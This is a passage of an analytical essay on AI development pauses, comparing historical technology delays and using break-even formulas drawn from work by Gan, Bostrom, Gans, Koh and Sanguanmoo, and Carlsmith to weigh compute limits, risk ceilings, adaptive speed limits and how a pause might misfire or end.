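In several cases, the people a measure was meant to delay also used the time. Soviet engineers prepared their next test series, and Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in secret. After the nuclear deal failed, Iran's engineers gained experience that no later agreement could take away. A measure that stops only the visible part of a project can therefore delay it much less than it appears to. This can happen with compute limits, which leave developers free to improve algorithms.

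The most productive pauses gave people a specific task. Asilomar's organisers had to find conditions under which experiments could restart, and the scientists at Geneva had to work out which tests a treaty could verify. The H5N1 researchers mainly wanted time for a public debate, which did take place. More time did not necessarily help. People learned less about preventing accidents from the 38-month funding pause than from the rules that followed Asilomar.

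Rules can also add to safety knowledge. The NIH guidelines of 1976 rewarded laboratories for making safer bacteria, and the search for a test ban led to funding for better seismology. Rules that only decide who may get funding give people much less reason to learn about safety. If nobody has to report accidents, later officials will also have to guess at the risks.

Few of these delays ended because someone had solved the underlying problem. The first phase of the Iran deal ended because Americans elected Trump, who had campaigned against it, and the Soviet government decided alone when to resume testing. People who plan to use every month of a delay should allow for it ending early. Delays can also run longer than planned, as the H5N1 pause did when it lasted six times as long as announced.

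### The delays that nobody noticed

These cases are a poor sample of all attempted delays. Historians write about a pause if it collapsed dramatically, started a public argument or came before something important. A project postponed and then quietly dropped leaves much less to study.

Sweden delayed deciding whether to build nuclear weapons for about ten years, then permanently decided against it. From the late 1950s, its government put off the decision while its scientists continued research that kept the option open. Sweden gave up that option when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Congressional Research Service mentions Sweden only as a country whose civilian programme could have led to weapons.

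Delay can look much less effective than it is if historians study failures more often than successes. If 60 of 100 delays succeed quietly and 40 fail in public, and historians study one in ten of the successes and three in four of the failures, they will have 6 successes and 30 failures. Delay will then seem to work in 17% of cases rather than 60%. Delay can also look more effective than it is. If the feared technology was harmless, as recombinant DNA mostly was, the pause looks like a success even though it prevented nothing. The record also can't include a failed delay that ended civilisation, because no historians would be left to study it.

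One partial remedy is to include attacks that governments considered but never carried out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys both actual and considered attacks, so readers can compare programmes that were bombed with others that came close. The two groups still differ from the start, because governments are more likely to bomb the programmes that worry them most, and those may be the ones whose leaders would have kept going anyway. If so, a simple comparison would make bombing look less effective than it is.

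## How should one choose when nobody knows whether the time will be used?

It can make sense to support a delay even if you doubt that people will use the time well. The decision depends on how much the delay would lower the risk if the time were used well and how much it would raise the risk if it weren't. In Gan's model, some AI rules are worth adopting if there is a one-in-ten chance that the time produces useful safety research, while others require a chance of about seven in ten.

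### The break-even probability

Suppose a delay lowers the probability of disaster by R percentage points if people use the time well and raises it by A points if they don't. If q is the chance that they use it well, the delay lowers the expected risk when qR is greater than (1 − q)A. That is the case if

q > A/(A + R).

The table applies this formula to Gan's results, which start from a 75% risk at full speed. The loss is the increase in risk if safety research achieves nothing.

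| Rule | Gain if the time is used (R) | Loss if it isn't (A) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | 58.6 points | 5.4 points | 8% |
| The same, with research a quarter as productive | 15.3 points | 5.4 points | 26% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 6.8 points | 16.8 points | 71% |
| More compute for safety, no slowdown | 29.1 points | None | Any chance |

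The AI Futures Project expects a different rule, its cap on risk, to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If minimum shares of compute also lowered it by 35 percentage points, their break-even chance would be 13%.

A break-even chance of 26% can be hard to reach because several things have to go right before a delay is useful. If there is a 60% chance that companies obey the rule, a 60% chance that the research then succeeds and a 60% chance that developers adopt the results, the chance of all three is only 22%. That is below the break-even chance, even though each step is more likely than not.

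Research can also succeed partly. A regulator might see a 50% chance that research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, a 25% chance that it is a quarter as productive, and a 25% chance that it produces nothing. With those odds, the minimum shares would lower the risk by about 32 points on average, and the rule on older models would raise it by about 4.

The formula so far leaves out the other harms of waiting, such as deaths that AI medicine might have prevented. If these are as bad as C percentage points of risk, the condition becomes q > (A + C)/(A + R). The 26% in the table then rises to 31% at Riggs's rate of one point for a year's delay, and hardly changes at Habryka's rate of 0.01 points.

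People can lower the break-even chance by ending a delay early if nobody is using the time. Suppose they could tell this a quarter of the way through and ended the delay then. If the added risk builds up evenly, A falls from 5.4 points to 1.35, and the break-even chance drops from 26% to 8%.

### Keeping the choice open

Option value is what people gain by being able to decide later, when they know more. Delaying a launch that nobody can undo keeps that choice open. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this to a company that expands a technology step by step. If the company holds back this year, it can still stop next year if it discovers a danger, but it will have given up a year's gains if the technology turns out to be safe.

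In the earlier launch example, where a year of waiting reveals how dangerous the launch is, launching at once is worth 48 years of ordinary life. Waiting is worth 49.75 years if people call off a dangerous launch, but 47.8 if they go ahead regardless. So waiting gains 1.75 years if people act on what they learn and loses 0.2 if they don't. By the break-even formula, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that they act on it is above 0.2/1.95, or about 10%.

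That 10% threshold applies to the combined chance of finding the danger and acting on it. If researchers would detect a dangerous system half the time, and the people in charge would heed half of the warnings, the chance is 25% and waiting is still worthwhile (ignoring false alarms). But waiting has no option value if those people have already decided to launch regardless of what the tests find, or never to launch at all.

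Under Bostrom's testing policy, the launch depends on test results instead of a date. Developers decide in advance to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's scenarios, testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

His tests are crude, since a system fails each one with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They are good at identifying very dangerous systems. A system with a 20% risk is four times as likely to pass as one with an 80% risk, so a single pass is strong evidence against an 80% risk. But a system with a 10% risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20% risk. Developers would need six passes in a row to double the odds that they had the safer system, assuming the risk stayed the same between tests.

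The policy also has to count every result. A system with an 80% risk passes one test in five, so a developer that kept testing until the system passed would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Someone other than the developer should therefore record the results, and the rule for launching should be public before the first test.

### Can people learn without releasing the technology?

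People learn from waiting only if they can study the danger without releasing the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about the risks over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the harm is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that starting slowly helps because a society can change course more easily before many industries depend on the new tools.

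Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that this result assumes people learn about harms as time passes, as in a laboratory. If they can discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing from a delay. Faster adoption can then be the more cautious policy, as long as they can withdraw the technology afterwards.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 per period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), but full use reveals whether it does this damage. If people can then withdraw a harmful technology, they have a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, so releasing it at once is worth 0.5 overall (−0.2 + 0.7).

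Waiting is better only if laboratories are good at finding the damage. If they detect a share λ of harmful technologies during the first period, waiting is worth 0.9λ − 0.2, which exceeds the 0.5 from releasing at once only if λ is above 78%. If people can't withdraw the technology, however, releasing it at once is worth −0.4, and waiting is worthwhile if laboratories detect more than 22% of harmful technologies.

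In general, if the benefit per period is b and the damage is d, people who can withdraw the technology should release it at once when the chance of damage is below 2b/(b + d), ignoring discounting and laboratory tests. In this example the limit is 40%, compared with 25% if use taught them nothing. (Gans's manuscript prints a different denominator, but its own derivation leads to this one.)

Gans's model can also favour gradual release. If the chance of damage is 20%, adoption is irreversible, and the chance of discovering the damage equals the share of the economy using the technology, the best policy is to start with two thirds of the economy. This is worth 0.47, compared with 0.40 for full release at once.

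The case for learning through use is weakest for existential risk, because people cannot learn from a disaster that kills them. Gans focuses on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. His argument supports releasing weaker models whose failures people can repair, but not a system that might escape control. Experience with the weaker models may still help people judge that system.

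Gans also recommends keeping other AI designs in development. Otherwise regulators might learn that the dominant design is harmful and have nothing safer to switch to.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

If a government sets the length of a pause or the company's shares of compute, each new model arrives on the same date however productive safety research is, so weak research leads to more dangerous models. A risk ceiling fixes the highest permitted hazard per month and lets the dates change. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays new models by up to 12 months at the fitted productivity, at which a month of research removes 8.3% of later hazard. The maximum delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

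A government with a close rival may be unable to accept a 52-month delay. It may also be unable to enforce a ceiling, since assessors would have to measure the hazard itself. The ceiling can make catastrophe more likely, because it slows development mostly near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, its effect on the probability of catastrophe ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. Minimum shares of compute lower the probability under all ten, by 15 to 71 points.

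Gan considers whether a government could promise both a ceiling of 0.0492 a month and a maximum delay of 12 months for any new model. Twelve months is about how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The minimum productivity follows from four steps.

1. Without any safety research, the final model would bring a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The stock of safety knowledge, S, must therefore reach ln(57), or about 4.05.
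2. If all compute goes to safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 months longer, so the company has 30 months.
4. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value, 30 months are too few under any rule.

That minimum is generous because it leaves no compute for developing the models. Gan also describes a policy that leaves some, in which the company first puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months. By then it has so many more chips that it can develop new models at the original pace with an eighth of its compute, and it uses the rest for safety research. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

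The table shows what a government can promise, depending on the lowest productivity it must allow for. The last column gives the risk if productivity is that low.

| Lowest possible productivity (fitted value = 1) | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
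| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The services are the value that customers get from AI over five years. At 0.69, customers receive nothing until month 30, a gap that few companies could finance without help. The five-year loss is only 13% because most of the value comes later, when models are better and there is more compute. At the fitted productivity, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then gives customers 39% of compute. Customers still lose about half of the first two years' services.

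Better evidence about safety productivity is therefore valuable even before the research improves. A government that could rule out productivity below the fitted value, instead of below 0.69, could make the same promises at less than a third of the cost. Gan's figures also assume that early knowledge keeps protecting later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, this kind of policy needs productivity above the fitted value.

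A monthly ceiling on hazard also limits the total risk only loosely. A hazard of exactly 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the full-speed figure. The policies in the table have a much lower chance because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on cumulative hazard would restrict the total risk directly.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

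Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it made every decision itself with the information it has, and the company is free to go slower.

The limit has to work even though the company knows more than the regulator and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than the rest of society. Suppose the technology brings society a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 4 if it is dangerous, but the company bears only a quarter of the loss. Society should stop once the chance of danger exceeds 20%, but the company would continue up to 50%. If the company privately estimates the chance at 30%, only the limit can make it stop. If it stops before reaching the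 limit, it must think that danger is more likely than safety, so society would want it to stop too.

This is why the limit gives the best worst-case guarantee in the model. Society does at least as well on average as if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company privately learns and however eager it is. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, obtained a similar guarantee for a regulator who learns nothing along the way, using a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

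The speed limit also has a practical advantage over other rules with the same guarantee, because it is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. If companies expected a rule to be replaced, they might change their behaviour to influence the next one, or ignore a threat they expect the regulator to withdraw. A fixed pause is vulnerable to this problem, since new evidence may give the government good reason to end it early or extend it.

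The proof does not determine where the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to monitor it. The proof also covers only one company with no foreign rival, and assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo regard the 2023 call for a six-month pause as premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. That is some evidence for learning through use, but a harmless outcome does not show that the precaution was unreasonable when the risk was unknown.

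### How a pause can misfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some are technical, such as an overhang of unused compute, but many are political. A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A campaign could also polarise opinion or prompt AI companies to play down the danger together.

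An early pause may damage its supporters' credibility if it produces no visible benefit. A failed call for a pause can do the same if development continues and no catastrophe follows. Suppose an early pause would lower the risk by 5 percentage points and a later one by 20. The early pause is still worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of the later one by more than 25 percentage points. Supporters can limit the loss of trust by saying beforehand what they want the pause to achieve, such as working inspections or a new set of tests, so that the public can judge it by those goals rather than by the absence of a disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign might also do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

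The opposite danger is that a pause never ends because people keep postponing the launch. Bostrom adds that this can happen even if everyone is consistent, because each new group of people in charge may be healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades.

Suppose a pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%, and that never launching would be as bad as extinction. The pause still improves the chance of a good outcome unless it has more than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. Anyone who thinks life without superintelligence would be well worth living can accept a higher chance of a permanent pause.

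Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, are the usual safeguard. But they conflict with the testing policy, because a pause could expire while the system is still failing its tests. A better version would require a new public decision on each date, based on the latest results. New Zealand's Covid-19 inquiry recommended regular outside reviews for a similar reason.

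The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company can't pause for long, because its rivals soon catch up. A government can keep a moratorium going for longer, especially if public hostility to AI helped bring it to power. An effective worldwide ban is the hardest to escape, because development couldn't continue in any country. So the better a pause works, the more important it is to decide beforehand how it will end.

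### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint while taking these dangers seriously. In *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he argues that people who accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but who oppose any restraint, are in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary. He wants governments and companies to gain the ability to restrain AI before they know whether they will need it, which he calls "building the brakes". That ability has option value even if nobody ever uses it.

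Carlsmith's test for continuing a pause is whether each further year lowers the risk from AI by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure is his rough estimate of the yearly existential risk from other causes, and the upper one is slightly above the share of people who die each year. He expects safety research to pass this test easily for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

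Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who would let AI development continue only after a formal proof of safety or near-unanimous agreement among scientists. If the remaining risk is 1% and research removes a tenth of it each year, another year of delay lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which barely meets the lower end of his range. He prefers checks at every stage of development, with a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough, rather than one long pause.

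He is fairly optimistic that such checks could work within one country. An aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly examine companies' safety evidence without controlling the models. The companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another.

This arrangement is much harder to set up between rival countries because they have no neutral party that both sides trust. Inspectors might need to see an American company's algorithms to judge whether its next model is safe, and the US would fear that the details would reach China. A leak could also shorten the pause by helping secret projects catch up. Countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything, by approving no further development, or by letting one country or alliance impose the rules. The last option is the most likely to give the enforcer dangerous power,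 particularly if the enforcer relies on AI for military superiority.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses. He notes that unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or government. But he thinks advocates of restraint too often dismiss the possibility that a slowdown could help authoritarian countries gain lasting dominance.

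Mutual restraint may still be easier to achieve than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose that a country that rushes always beats one that doesn't. Slowing down then raises the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival rushes and lowers it by 40 if the rival also slows down. By the break-even formula, slowing down lowers the overall risk if the rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. That threshold is higher if you also care about who ends up in control, and a rival that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever you do.

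A pause also has to last long enough to serve its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than ten years, because researchers must first develop the methods and the enhanced people must then do the work. Another option is to copy human brains in software, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that. He doubts that countries could sustain a pause for decades, since they would struggle to detect secret work on algorithms. He would therefore use the time mainly for alignment research, with AI doing much of the work. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research to campaign for a ban. Giving up that research would make a pause less likely to produce anything useful.
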